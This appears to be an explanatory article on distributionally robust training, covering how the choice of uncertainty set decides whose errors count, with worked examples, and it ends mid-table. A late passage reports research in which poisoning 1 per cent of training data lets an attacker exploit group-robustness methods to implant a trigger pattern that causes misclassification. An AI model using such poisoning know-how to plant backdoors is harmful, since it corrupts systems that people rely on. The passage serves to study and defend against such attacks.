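# Whose errors count when choosing an uncertainty set for robust training

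## What is an uncertainty set?

An uncertainty set is the collection of data distributions on which a designer trains a machine-learning model to do well. (Operations researchers usually call it an "ambiguity set".) In ordinary training, the designer assumes that future data will look like the training data. But nobody knows exactly what data a model will be used on, so in robust training the designer tries to keep the model's errors as low as possible under the worst distribution in the set. A model often cannot lower its errors for everyone at once, so the choice of set determines whose errors count most during training.

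Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained models to tell blond hair from dark using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs, less than 1 per cent, show blond men. A model that treats a female face as evidence of blond hair can be right about most of the photographs and still wrong about many of those 1,387. Researchers call such a link a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but not where people use the model.

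### From the average to the worst case

Training needs a measure of error. A loss is a number that scores how wrong a model's output is on one example, with zero for a perfect answer. A data distribution gives the probability of meeting each possible example, that is, each pairing of an input x with its correct label y. Write θ for a model and ℓ(θ; x, y) for its loss on an example. Average-loss training, whose technical name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), takes n training examples and finds the model with the lowest mean loss:

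minimise over θ: (1/n) × Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

A group weight is the share of influence that a group's loss has on the trained model. Average-loss training counts every example equally, so each group's weight is its share of the training examples. For blond men in CelebA, that is 0.85 per cent.

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) keeps the loss and changes the objective. Let 𝒬 stand for the uncertainty set and Q for any one distribution in it. The designer now solves

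minimise over θ: max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

where E_Q is the expected loss when examples come from Q. If 𝒬 contains nothing but the training distribution, this is average-loss training again. If 𝒬 contains every distribution over the possible examples, all information about what is common and what is rare drops out, and the model has to prepare for the single worst example anyone could draw. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, place DRO between these two poles, with the choice of set fixing how near it comes to either.

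The formula can also be read as a game. A learner proposes a model, and an adversary then picks the distribution in the set on which that model has the highest loss. The learner tries to make that loss as small as possible. The adversary is just a way to interpret the "max" in the formula, and Rahimian and Mehrotra trace the idea to John von Neumann's game theory. Under certain conditions, chiefly convexity, the game has an equilibrium at which neither player gains by changing their choice. The robust model then also has the lowest average loss on the distribution the adversary has chosen. Robust training therefore amounts to average-loss training for a population with a different make-up, and the uncertainty set limits what that make-up can be. Neural networks do not meet the convexity condition, so this result is not guaranteed for them, though it is still a useful way to think about robust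 training.

### A small example

Suppose a company is choosing between two speech recognisers. Nine in ten of its recorded speakers have accent A and one in ten has accent B. A recogniser's loss is the share of words it gets wrong.

| | Accent A (90%) | Accent B (10%) | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Model 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Average-loss training yields Model 1. If the uncertainty set contains every possible mix of the two accents, DRO yields Model 2, because the adversary chooses a population made up entirely of B speakers for either model. If 90 A speakers and 10 B speakers say 100 words each, moving from Model 1 to Model 2 removes 300 errors for the B speakers and adds 900 for the A speakers.

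The two models tie when B speakers make up 25 per cent of the population. A designer who thinks their share could never reach that level, and limits the uncertainty set accordingly, will still choose Model 1. So whether the two objectives disagree depends on how far the adversary may shift the mix, as well as on the decision to care about the worst case.

### Four ways to draw the set

The method came from operations research and statistics, long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock before knowing demand. Scarf's vendor knew only the mean and variance of demand, so the set held every distribution with those values. The phrase "distributional robustness" comes from the statistician Peter Huber, who was concerned with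 outliers in data. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so sets like Scarf's include some that are implausible to anyone with plenty of data. In the 2010s researchers therefore began to build sets around the observed data. Language model developers now use DRO to choose the mixture of training data and to fit models to the preferences of different groups, according to *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

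One common set is a ball of distributions around the training data, with distance measured by a divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same events. The best known is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between those probabilities. In the speech data, raising the share of B speakers from 10 to 20 per cent gives a divergence of about 0.044, and raising it to 50 per cent gives about 0.51, so a ball of radius 0.05 includes the first change but not the second. The designer does not have to name the accents, because the adversary can put extra weight on any examples with high loss, and this gives some protection to groups nobody has listed. But the adversary can only reweight. Wen and Yang (2026) point out in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* that a ball of this type cannot contain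 inputs that have zero probability in the reference data, so an accent that nobody recorded stays outside it at any radius. Sagawa and colleagues raise the opposite worry, that a ball can also admit implausible distributions and so produce a model that is too pessimistic.

Transport distance, also called Wasserstein distance, gives a differently shaped ball. Kuhn and colleagues explain it as the least work needed to reshape one pile of sand into another, where the work depends on how much sand moves and how far. If a model uses patients' blood pressure readings, the simplest version of the distance treats a fault that shifts every reading by 2 units the same as one that shifts a tenth of the readings by 20. Both faults can produce values absent from the training data, which a divergence ball would rule out. The limit on distance applies to the population as a whole, so the adversary may use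 all of it on a few patients. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, trained neural networks with a version of this set that replaces the hard limit with a penalty on movement. Wen and Yang note that the exact problem is hard to solve and that the usual approximations can let in distributions unlike any real data. They propose confining the adversary to distributions that a generative model, one trained to produce realistic data, can express.

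Group DRO takes a list of named groups and lets the adversary mix them in any proportions. In CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues crossed hair colour with gender to get four groups. If P_g is the distribution of group g and q_g its share, the set contains every Q = Σ q_g P_g whose shares are non-negative and sum to one. A weighted average can never exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it, so the adversary does best by putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss. The objective then reduces to

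minimise over θ: max over groups g of E_{P_g}[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

The weight on blond men, which was 0.85 per cent, can now be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) describes average-loss training as biased towards the environments that dominate the training data, and group DRO as biased towards those where the model does badly. The adversary cannot change the mix within a group, so if the model fails on blond men photographed in poor light, those photographs keep their ordinary share of the group.

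Adversarial training works on individual inputs. The designer allows a small change δᵢ to each training input and trains against the most damaging one. In the notation of *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020), with small changes of notation, the objective is

minimise over θ: (1/n) × Σᵢ max over δᵢ of ℓ(θ; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ), with no component of δᵢ larger than ε

For a photograph of a road sign, ε caps how much the brightness of any pixel may change, and the label stays fixed. *Adversarial flows* (2024) proves that training against the worst such change is equivalent to DRO over a set of distributions defined by a transport distance that depends only on the longest move, not on how much of the data moves. Each example therefore has its own limit, whereas the blood-pressure adversary had one budget for all examples. The objective still weights each photograph's worst-case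 loss by 1/n, so groups keep the same weights as under average-loss training, and a model can be robust in this sense while performing badly on a small group.

### What the designer has to decide

Someone has to choose the uncertainty set before the mathematics can begin. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) calls the range of permitted weights "a subjective design choice" because nobody knows the actual test distribution. Choosing the set involves four decisions: which units to protect, how large to make the set, what scale to use for comparing errors, and how much more weight to give the worst case than the rest.

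The units may be named groups, single inputs, or any collection of examples that the adversary is allowed to emphasise. When they are groups, the list reflects the designer's beliefs about how the world might change. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016), an early paper on sets of this type, states that users build in their assumptions about the shift when they specify the groupings. The list also hides variation within each group. Model 2's loss of 0.30 on accent B could be 0.05 for half of those speakers and 0.55 for the other half, but an objective written in terms of A and B would have the same value as if every speaker's loss were 0.30.

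The size of an uncertainty set can by itself change which model DRO selects. In the speech example, the tie at 25 per cent corresponds to a Kullback–Leibler radius of about 0.092, if every speaker with a given accent has the same loss. Below that radius DRO yields Model 1, and above it Model 2. More generally, Kuhn and colleagues report that the effect of the radius depends on how fast it shrinks as the number of training examples, N, grows. If it shrinks faster than 1/√N, DRO behaves like average-loss training. At exactly that rate, DRO adds a modest correction against overfitting. If the radius shrinks more slowly, the shape of the set dominates the result. A small ball therefore mainly protects against an unlucky sample, while a large one is for cases where the population of interest differs from the one sampled. As the radius becomes very large, the data stops mattering. For example,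 the survey describes a proof that as an investor allows for ever larger errors in the estimated returns, the best portfolio approaches an equal split among all the available assets. In adversarial training, the designer chooses both the measure of distance and the budget ε, and *On adversarial robustness and the use of Wasserstein ascent-descent dynamics* (2023) stresses that the resulting protection is against the specific attacker those choices describe.

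The formulas above all use raw loss, which makes the scale of comparison easy to overlook. Suppose a third group of speakers calls in over bad telephone lines, and no available model can get its loss below 0.50. If groups are compared on raw loss, the adversary may keep putting weight on that group long after training has stopped helping it. Designers can instead compare regret, which is a group's loss minus the lowest loss that any model of the same class could reach for that group. They can also compare relative improvement, which is the reduction in a group's loss from a baseline model, divided by the largest reduction achievable for that group.

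Finally, the designer can make the worst case less extreme. Rahimian and Mehrotra show that mixing the overall average with the average over the worst-off tail is equivalent to putting a floor and a cap on the weight of each case. If the overall average and the worst fifth each get half the weight, each case can count for between half and three times its share of the training data. Accent B could then rise from 10 to 30 per cent of the total, just past the point where the two models tie, and Model 2 wins by 0.23 to 0.25. If the worst fifth gets only a quarter of the weight, accent B's cap falls to 20 per cent and Model 1 wins again.

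Such limits also serve a practical purpose, because the worst case is often full of outliers. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* cites a method called DORO that discards a fraction of the highest-loss examples for this reason. But a high loss may come from either a mislabelled photograph or a correctly labelled photograph of someone whose group is rare in the data, and the designer cannot tell from the loss alone which was discarded.

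## Is choosing the set a factual question or a moral one?

An uncertainty set can be a forecast of the distributions a model may be used on, or a judgment about which people deserve protection from its errors. Both readings often lead to the same formula, but different evidence bears on them. Later data can show that a forecast left out something that happened, but can't settle in the same way whether a designer was wrong to protect a group, because that depends on what the designer owes the people in it.

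Kuhn and colleagues take the forecast reading when they define the set as a family of distributions consistent with the available structural or statistical information. The philosophers Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, leave room for both readings. They argue that the user decides the range of shifts and should ask both which changes might occur and which worst case calls for a guarantee. They add that nobody can avoid this choice by including every shift, because every model does badly on some distribution.

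In the speech example, a company that treats the set as a forecast will keep Model 1 if it concludes that the share of B speakers could not rise from 10 per cent to 25 per cent, where the two recognisers tie. A company that wants to protect B speakers may choose Model 2 even if it is certain the share will stay at 10 per cent, because Model 1 gets 60 per cent of their words wrong.

### One formula, two motives

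Sagawa and colleagues give both factual and moral reasons in the same paper. They describe the uncertainty set as encoding "the possible test distributions" on which a model should perform well, which treats the choice as a forecast. But they also object to models that "violate equity considerations".

The reason to train on the worst group depends on the dataset. Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds against land or water backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the task is to tell whether they agree or contradict each other. Models tend to treat words such as "never" as a sign of contradiction. The groups in these datasets are not people with a stake in how they are labeled, so the main reason to train on the worst group is that backgrounds and phrasing may change.

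CelebA's images show people, and a model that fails on blond men serves them worse than others whether or not they become more common. The group DRO set for CelebA includes a population made up entirely of blond men. Such a population is far-fetched as a forecast, so including it makes more sense as a judgment that errors on blond men should not count for less because the data contain few of them.

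The two motives still appear together. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) grouped patients by the combination of medical tests they had received and trained one model for all the groups. They note that the mix of groups may change as clinical practice evolves, and that even if it doesn't, a model with a low average loss may still work poorly for some groups, especially small ones.

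The difference matters when a forecast turns out to be wrong. Group DRO assumes that each group will look as it did in training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that most existing methods lose a good deal of worst-group accuracy when the mix of bird species within the minority group of Waterbirds shifts. A designer who meant the set as a forecast should widen it to cover changes within groups, but this result is no reason to stop protecting the group.

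### How a set implies weights

A designer who picks an uncertainty set also picks a weight for each group, usually without seeing it. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, proved a theorem that makes this precise. Take a finite list of distributions P₁, …, P_K and write C_k(θ) for the expected loss of model θ on P_k. Suppose that θ* is a local minimum of the worst-case loss, meaning that no small change to the model lowers the largest of the C_k, and that each C_k is differentiable there. Then there are weights λ₁, …, λ_K, non-negative and summing to one, such that

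Σₖ λₖ ∇C_k(θ*) = 0

The gradient ∇C_k is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each model parameter. The equation means that θ* is a stationary point of the weighted average Σ λ_k C_k, where that average is flat in every direction.

The proof is by contradiction. The gradient for each distribution points in the direction in which the loss on that distribution rises fastest. Suppose that no weighted average of the gradients equals zero. Then, by a standard result in geometry, every loss increases in some shared direction. A small step the opposite way would lower every loss, including the largest, which contradicts the assumption that no small step from θ* can lower the largest loss.

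If there are two groups, either their gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of the gradients is zero. When they are opposite, the weights act as an exchange rate between the two groups' losses. For example, if lowering accent B's loss by 0.01 near the robust model raises accent A's by 0.03, the changes cancel only if B has a weight of 0.75 and A a weight of 0.25. If 90 of every 100 speakers have accent A, one B speaker then counts for as much as 27 A speakers, whereas average-loss training counts every speaker equally. This ratio follows from the choice of set and the shape of the losses, though the designer never specified it.

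A stationary point can be a maximum rather than a minimum. Słowik and Bottou illustrate this with two losses that, apart from a tiny extra term, are tanh(1 + w) and tanh(1 − w), where w is the only parameter. The larger of the two is lowest at w = 0, the robust solution, where both are about 0.76. At w = 1 one loss is 0.96 and the other is 0, so their average is only 0.48. The robust solution is a local maximum of the equally weighted average, so training on that average would move away from it. Sagawa and colleagues construct a similar case in which DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every weighting gives a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

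Such cases arise only when the loss is not convex, as in neural networks. Słowik and Bottou expect them to be rare in large networks, and they show that the usual DRO algorithms would fail to find these solutions anyway. If they are right, DRO in practice differs little from average-loss training on a well-chosen mixture of the groups. But that mixture can be hard to find. When Sagawa and colleagues sampled every MultiNLI group equally often, worst-group accuracy was 64.8 per cent, compared with 77.7 per cent with DRO.

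The weights also change with the set-up. In a later version of the work, *On the Relation between Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Curation*, Słowik, Bottou and colleagues (2022) stress that the equivalent training distribution "is not universal". Słowik and Bottou conclude that no single way of setting up DRO guarantees socially acceptable results, just as no single training set is robust for every purpose. Someone has to decide which gaps between groups are acceptable. Słowik and Bottou regard that decision as separate from the mathematics, although a designer can express it by subtracting a constant from each group's loss.

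### Who gains when the average rises?

Słowik and Bottou also give an example with a linear classifier and two groups, a majority and a minority, where the boundary between the two classes differs from one group to the other.

| | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 97% | 58% | 77.5% |
| DRO | 83% | 82% | 82.5% |

On these figures DRO helps the minority, but it raises overall accuracy only if the minority is more than about 37 per cent of the population. DRO also has the higher reported average, which would make the choice easy, but that average is a plain mean of the two group accuracies, as if each group were half of the population. If the minority's share is m, average-loss training gets 97 − 39m per cent of people right and DRO gets 83 − m per cent, so DRO comes out ahead only when 38m is greater than 14.

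When the minority makes up 10 per cent of the population, overall accuracy falls from 93.1 to 82.9 per cent. Among 1,000 people, the model would be correct for 24 more members of the minority and 126 fewer members of the majority.

The plain mean weights groups equally, while the population average weights people equally, and neither is a mistake. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) describe such weights as the relative social cost of errors in each group. If 90 per cent of people belong to one group, they write, a weight of 0.9 is a natural choice, but a planner who does not want the larger group to overshadow the smaller one might choose 0.5. In Słowik and Bottou's example, DRO improves the average under a weight of 0.5 but worsens it by ten percentage points under a weight of 0.9.

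### The argument that the choice is partly moral

One premise of the argument is that the groups share one model, and often they have to. Fallah and colleagues point out that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lending decisions based on race or sex, and that the usual interpretation rules out separate models for different groups. Cost can also rule them out, since a hospital would have to monitor and maintain a model for every group of patients.

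The next premise is that, beyond some point, a designer can lower one group's errors only by raising another's. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, offer an example from lending. Frequent changes of address may be a good sign in high-income borrowers, who move for new opportunities, and a bad sign in low-income borrowers, who move because of evictions. Suppose that 80 per cent of high-income frequent movers would repay a loan and 30 per cent of low-income ones would, and that the model uses data on address changes but not incomes. If it approves every frequent mover, it is wrong about 20 per cent of the high-income applicants and 70 per cent of the low-income ones. If it refuses them all, it is wrong about 80 and 30 per cent respectively.

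The last premise is that data alone do not determine how much extra error for one group is worth accepting to reduce another's. With unlimited data, a designer could work out every combination of group errors that some model can achieve and discard any that allows a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one group better off and none worse off. Fallah and colleagues call the frontier of remaining options "a purely technological object". Choosing a point on it still requires a judgment about whose errors matter more. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, find a similar frontier within DRO. As the set grows, the solutions trace out a trade-off between performance and robustness, and the type of set determines which measure of robustness applies. Their frontier helps a designer choose a size by showing how much performance each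 one gives up for robustness, but the designer still has to decide how much to give up.

If all of these premises hold, choosing an uncertainty set includes a judgement about whose errors matter more. This does not show that the worst-off group should come first, and forecasts still matter a great deal to the choice. The conclusion also has little relevance when the person choosing the set bears all the losses. Scarf's newsvendor, for example, risks only his own profit, so his choice is mostly about how cautious to be.

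### Would a large enough model remove the conflict?

One objection to the second premise is that groups may compete only because the model is too small to learn what each of them needs, so a bigger model would solve the problem. Multilingual language models provide some support for this. Adding languages to a model can make it worse at the ones it already handles, an effect called the "curse of multilinguality". *ATLAS* (2025) finds the effect mild, partly because languages also help one another, and finds that enlarging the model offsets it more than adding data does. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) agrees that extra capacity can reduce the penalty, but warns that good average quality does not protect every language.

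A larger model cannot remove all competition, though. Liang and colleagues let the designer use any rule that maps the inputs to a decision, so their model has no limit on capacity, and the groups' errors can still conflict. In the lending example, the high-income and low-income movers have identical inputs, so even a larger model could not approve one group and refuse the other. Liang and colleagues prove that the conflict disappears if the inputs reveal each person's group, because a single model can then give both groups their lowest achievable error. A lender that could see income would be wrong about 20 per cent of the high-income movers and 30 per cent of the low-income ones. A text usually reveals its own language, which may help to explain why competition between languages is mild.

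So the objection holds where the model can tell the groups apart and has enough capacity and data to perform well on each. Lenders often cannot meet the first condition because the law forbids them to use group membership. Even very large networks can lack enough data. Sagawa and colleagues found that such networks can fit nearly every training example in every group and still fail on new examples from the rare groups.

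### Can past shifts supply the set?

Another objection is that designers could estimate the set and leave their values out of it. A hospital with twenty years of patient records, for example, can build a set from how its patients changed over that time. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Guo, 2026) trains a neural network to produce the set, including a radius that varies with conditions. In an investment test, this method had lower losses in bad cases than a similar method with a fixed radius, even though its average radius was smaller. This is good evidence that data can improve the forecast.

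But Guo trains the radius partly on the losses from the final decisions, so the method needs an objective before it can learn a set. An investor can supply one easily, because all the money is in one portfolio. A hospital would first have to decide how to add up the losses of different patients.

The designer must also decide how unlikely a distribution has to be before excluding it from the set. Freiesleben and Grote note that every scenario inside the set counts equally, however improbable, so a one-in-a-hundred shift can determine the whole model if it falls just inside the boundary. Where to put that boundary depends on how harmful the resulting errors would be, and for whom.

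Even a perfect forecast may not determine whom to protect. If the speech company knew from decades of records that the share of B speakers would stay near 10 per cent, the estimated set would yield Model 1. The company still could not tell from those records whether Model 1's error rate for B speakers is acceptable.

### Is average-loss training a neutral default?

Someone might accept that an uncertainty set involves a moral choice and take this as a reason not to use one. On this view, average-loss training just follows the data, and only departures from it need defending.

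But average-loss training has weights too. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) describes average performance as embedding a utilitarian value, since it ranks systems by the total benefit to everyone, and notes that over-represented groups can dominate the result. Liang and colleagues place this preference in the same family as the one behind group DRO, the maximin rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls, which ranks options by how well the worst-off party fares.

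The weights in average-loss training also come from the dataset, which may not match the population. In the hospital data, Konti and colleagues observe, a group's share reflects how often doctors happened to order a particular combination of tests. Past errors can also affect the shares. Słowik and Bottou describe speakers with minority accents who give up on a voice assistant because it works badly for them, and so contribute less data and get even less weight in the next round of training. A designer who believes that every person should count equally would have to correct for this instead of using average-loss training on the data as they stand.

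Correcting the weights may not be enough either. Fallah and colleagues show that when data are limited, estimation error can raise one group's errors while lowering the other's, so the finished model in effect reflects different weights from the ones the planner intended.

There is still a serious case for minimising the average error. If the data represent the population well, doing so gives each person the same weight and leads to the fewest errors overall. This is a moral argument for one set of weights, and it has to be judged against the arguments for others.

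## Who is protected when no groups are named?

Group DRO needs a list of groups and a group label for every training example, and many designers have neither. Online services rarely hold full demographic information, and Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues note in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) that it can also be unclear in advance which groups need protection. These designers can instead let the adversary reweight individual examples, as in the divergence balls described earlier. The size of the uncertainty set then determines which minorities are protected.

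### The worst-off fraction

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the simplest objective of this kind. The designer picks a fraction α, and the CVaR of a model is its mean loss on the fraction α of examples where its loss is highest. In terms of an uncertainty set, the adversary may choose any distribution Q that gives no example more than 1/α times its probability under the training distribution P:

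CVaR_α(θ) = max of E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)] over all Q with Q ≤ P/α

The adversary maximizes expected loss by raising the probability of each example to the cap, starting with the highest-loss example, until the probabilities add up to one. All the probability then falls on exactly the worst fraction α of examples.

No group with a share of at least α can have a mean loss above the CVaR. Suppose a group has share s. Restricting the population to that group multiplies each member's probability by 1/s. If s is at least α, this respects the cap, so the restricted population belongs to the set and the worst-case loss is at least the group's mean loss. This also holds for overlapping groups and groups nobody has thought of. The guarantee weakens in proportion for smaller groups, so a group with share α/2 can have a mean loss of up to twice the CVaR.

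In the speech example, suppose every speaker with a given accent has the same loss. At α = 0.1, the worst-off tenth consists of the B speakers, so the CVaR is 0.60 for Model 1 and 0.30 for Model 2. At α = 0.2, A speakers make up half of the tail, and the CVaRs are 0.35 and 0.25. The models tie at α = 0.4, and above that Model 1 has the lower CVaR. Minimizing CVaR therefore selects the better model for B speakers at any α below 0.4, although the formal guarantee covers them only when α is at most 0.1.

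### How small can a protected group be?

Hashimoto and colleagues used a ball around the training distribution instead, with distance measured by the chi-squared divergence:

D(Q‖P) = E_P[(Q/P − 1)²]

Here Q/P is the factor by which the adversary multiplies an example's probability, so the divergence is the average squared departure of that factor from 1. If α_min is the share of the smallest group the designer wants to protect, they prove that a ball of radius

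r = (1/α_min − 1)²

is large enough. The worst-case loss over that ball is at least as high as the mean loss of every group with a share of α_min or more. The radius is 1 for a group that makes up half of the population, 16 for a fifth, 81 for a tenth and 9,801 for a hundredth.

This formula is more cautious than it needs to be. No member of a group with share α has a factor above 1/α, and the factors average 1, so the average of their squares is at most 1/α. The group's divergence from the whole population is therefore at most 1/α − 1. A ball of radius 81, which the designer may have chosen with a tenth of the population in mind, contains every group down to about 1.2 per cent. It also contains the whole CVaR set for α = 0.1, so the chi-squared objective is never lower than the CVaR at the same α, as Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove in *DORO*. This wider protection makes the model more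 pessimistic.

The two sets also distribute weight differently. CVaR gives everyone in the tail the same weight. The chi-squared ball gives no weight to examples below a loss threshold, and above it an example's weight grows with its loss. In an example from Hashimoto and colleagues, a model must output a single number for two groups, one at −1 and one at +1, and a person's loss is the distance between that number and their group. If the group at +1 makes up a tenth of the population, average-loss training returns about −1, while DRO returns a number close to 0, the midpoint.

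The guarantee is most informative when losses are similar within each group. It is weaker when a group with low average loss includes a small fraction of members with very high losses, because DRO then focuses on those members and may do little for a group whose members all have moderately high losses. Hashimoto and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, partly because the minorities it identifies may not be those that have suffered past discrimination.

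### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto and colleagues also modelled the feedback loop described earlier, in which badly served speakers leave and lose weight when the company retrains. A group's number of users in the next round is

users × ν(loss) + newcomers

where ν is the fraction who stay, which falls as the group's loss rises.

Suppose that, with either model, 1,000 new speakers of each accent try the speech recogniser in every round, and the share of each group who leave equals that group's loss. Under Model 1, the numbers settle at 10,000 A speakers and about 1,670 B speakers, so B speakers make up 14 per cent of users. Under Model 2, they settle at 5,000 and about 3,330, so B speakers make up 40 per cent. Average-loss training switches models at 25 per cent, which lies between these two shares, so the company will keep whichever model it starts with. DRO selects Model 2 in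 either case if its ball is large enough to reach the B speakers.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the idea on simulated data with two groups, each gaining 1,000 newcomers per round. One classifier was accurate for both groups, but the best linear classifier for either group alone was right only half the time on the other. Under average-loss training, the groups began with similar accuracy, but chance differences grew, and in most runs the minority's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. DRO, set up for a smallest group share of 20 per cent, kept accuracy at about 80 per cent. When they cut the minority to 1 per cent of the data, its accuracy was still 75 per cent.

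They then tried text autocomplete, using 366,361 tweets that earlier researchers had sorted by estimated dialect into African-American English and Standard-American English. A thousand online workers each retyped ten tweets in one dialect using one of ten autocomplete systems, then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the user base would evolve. DRO raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 70 to 85 per cent, with a slight fall for the majority dialect. The result is encouraging, but the workers were copying assigned tweets, whatever their own dialect, and the study did not observe anyone leaving a service.

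### Bad records look like neglected people

Sets built from losses alone also give weight to mislabelled records. With ten training records and α = 0.2, CVaR is the mean of the two highest losses. Suppose two records are mislabelled and have a loss of 2.0 each, three belong to a real minority and have a loss of 0.4 each, and the other five have a loss of 0.1 each. The objective is 2.0, and it depends only on the two mislabelled records. Cutting the minority's losses from 0.4 to 0.1 would not change it. The guarantee holds, since the minority is 30 per cent of the data and its mean loss is below 2.0, but it does not help the people in that minority. The chi-squared ball for a smallest share of 20 per cent has the same worst case, because it also lets the adversary put all the weight on the mislabelled records.

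Statisticians have traditionally dealt with outliers by doing the opposite of DRO. Kuhn and colleagues point out that many estimators in robust statistics come from optimising for the best distribution in a set instead of the worst, which gives less weight to examples that fit badly. A designer who wants to protect unknown minorities and also ignore errors needs to combine the two approaches.

Zhai and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. DRO had lower average and worst-group accuracy than average-loss training, and both figures jumped up and down during training. They then removed the 200 training records with the highest loss, retrained the model and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049. On the remaining records, DRO was accurate and stable. When they flipped a fifth of the remaining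 labels, average-loss training was barely affected, but DRO performed much worse and became unstable again.

The proposed remedy, DORO, drops the highest losses from each batch before applying DRO. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. In CivilComments, the model must classify online comments as toxic or harmless.

| Dataset | Average-loss training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
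| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 |

DORO did better than plain CVaR on all three datasets, though the gain on COMPAS is tiny. On CelebA, plain CVaR had already helped the worst group considerably, though average accuracy fell from 95.0 to 82.8 per cent.

Zhai and colleagues trained without group labels in these experiments, but they still chose the final model by its worst-group accuracy on separate data that had them. None of the strategies they tried for choosing a model without group labels worked satisfactorily. The groups they named for model selection, 16 of them on CelebA, therefore still influenced who benefited.

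The best settings were also largely unrelated to the size of the smallest group. That group is about 0.8 per cent of the CelebA data, but DORO worked best with α at 25 per cent, where the theory no longer provides any guarantee for the group. In the same experiment, DORO discarded 1 per cent of the examples, which is more than the whole group.

The theory gives another reason for doubt about very small groups. If a share c of the records is bad and the designer discards that share, Zhai and colleagues prove that the worst-group loss on clean data is at most the larger of three times the DORO objective and

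(3σ/α) × √(c/(1 − c))

where σ is a ceiling on the root-mean-square loss and α is the share of the smallest group. With 1 per cent bad records, this expression is about 1.5σ for a group of 20 per cent but 38σ for a group of 0.8 per cent. A bound that high promises almost nothing. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that the DORO algorithm has no proof of convergence, and that its filter can fail even at the simple task of estimating a mean from contaminated data.

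The problem gets worse when someone plants bad records on purpose (poisoning). In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied two methods that guess which examples belong to minorities and give them extra influence. They poisoned 1 per cent of the Waterbirds dataset, where waterbirds on land are the rarest group. One of the methods, Just Train Twice, marked 94.6 per cent of the waterbirds on land for extra influence, along with 98.5 per cent of the planted records and only 5 per cent of the majority groups. On CelebA, the attack was meant to make the model misclassify any photograph with a certain pattern on it. It succeeded 97.7 per cent of the time with Just Train Twice, and 0.3 per cent when the researchers stopped the method from amplifying the planted records.

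Defences against poisoning have the reverse effect. A defence called EPIc removes training examples that look isolated from the rest. On a tenth of CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 40.5 per cent with EPIc and 54.8 per cent with a version that could not remove minority examples. Overall accuracy was about 94 per cent in both cases, so a designer who checked only the average would not notice the damage.

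Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that planted records will nearly always have a higher loss than real minority examples. The proof assumes that the attacker takes examples from the group the model classifies most confidently and flips their labels, and that the model's confidence does not vary too much within groups. Any loss threshold low enough to include the minority examples then also includes the planted records. A designer could in principle discard the examples with the highest losses and amplify those with the next highest, much as DORO does. However, when the researchers combined a defence with a group-robustness method, a setting strict enough to stop the attack also removed too many minority examples for the amplification to help, and a looser one left enough planted records for the attack to succeed.

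They suggest that one might tell the two apart with a small trusted dataset, free of poisoned examples and balanced across groups. But building it requires deciding which groups to balance, which label-free methods were meant to avoid.

### Different sets penalise different kinds of spread

Choosing a size does not settle who gains, because sets of different shapes respond to different parts of the range of losses. Gotoh and colleagues measure this with what they call worst-case sensitivity, the rate at which the worst-case loss starts to rise as the set grows from nothing. If V(r) is the worst-case expected loss over a set of size r, the sensitivity S is the limit of (V(r) − V(0))/g(r) as r shrinks to zero. The scaling g(r) is √r for smooth divergences such as chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler, and r for the other sets they study. So for a small set,

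worst-case loss ≈ average loss + g(r) × S

They prove that S always measures how spread out the losses are, but the set determines which measure of spread it is. The table applies four of their results to the ten records above, before and after a change that cuts the minority's losses from 0.4 to 0.1.

| Uncertainty set | Spread it penalises | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
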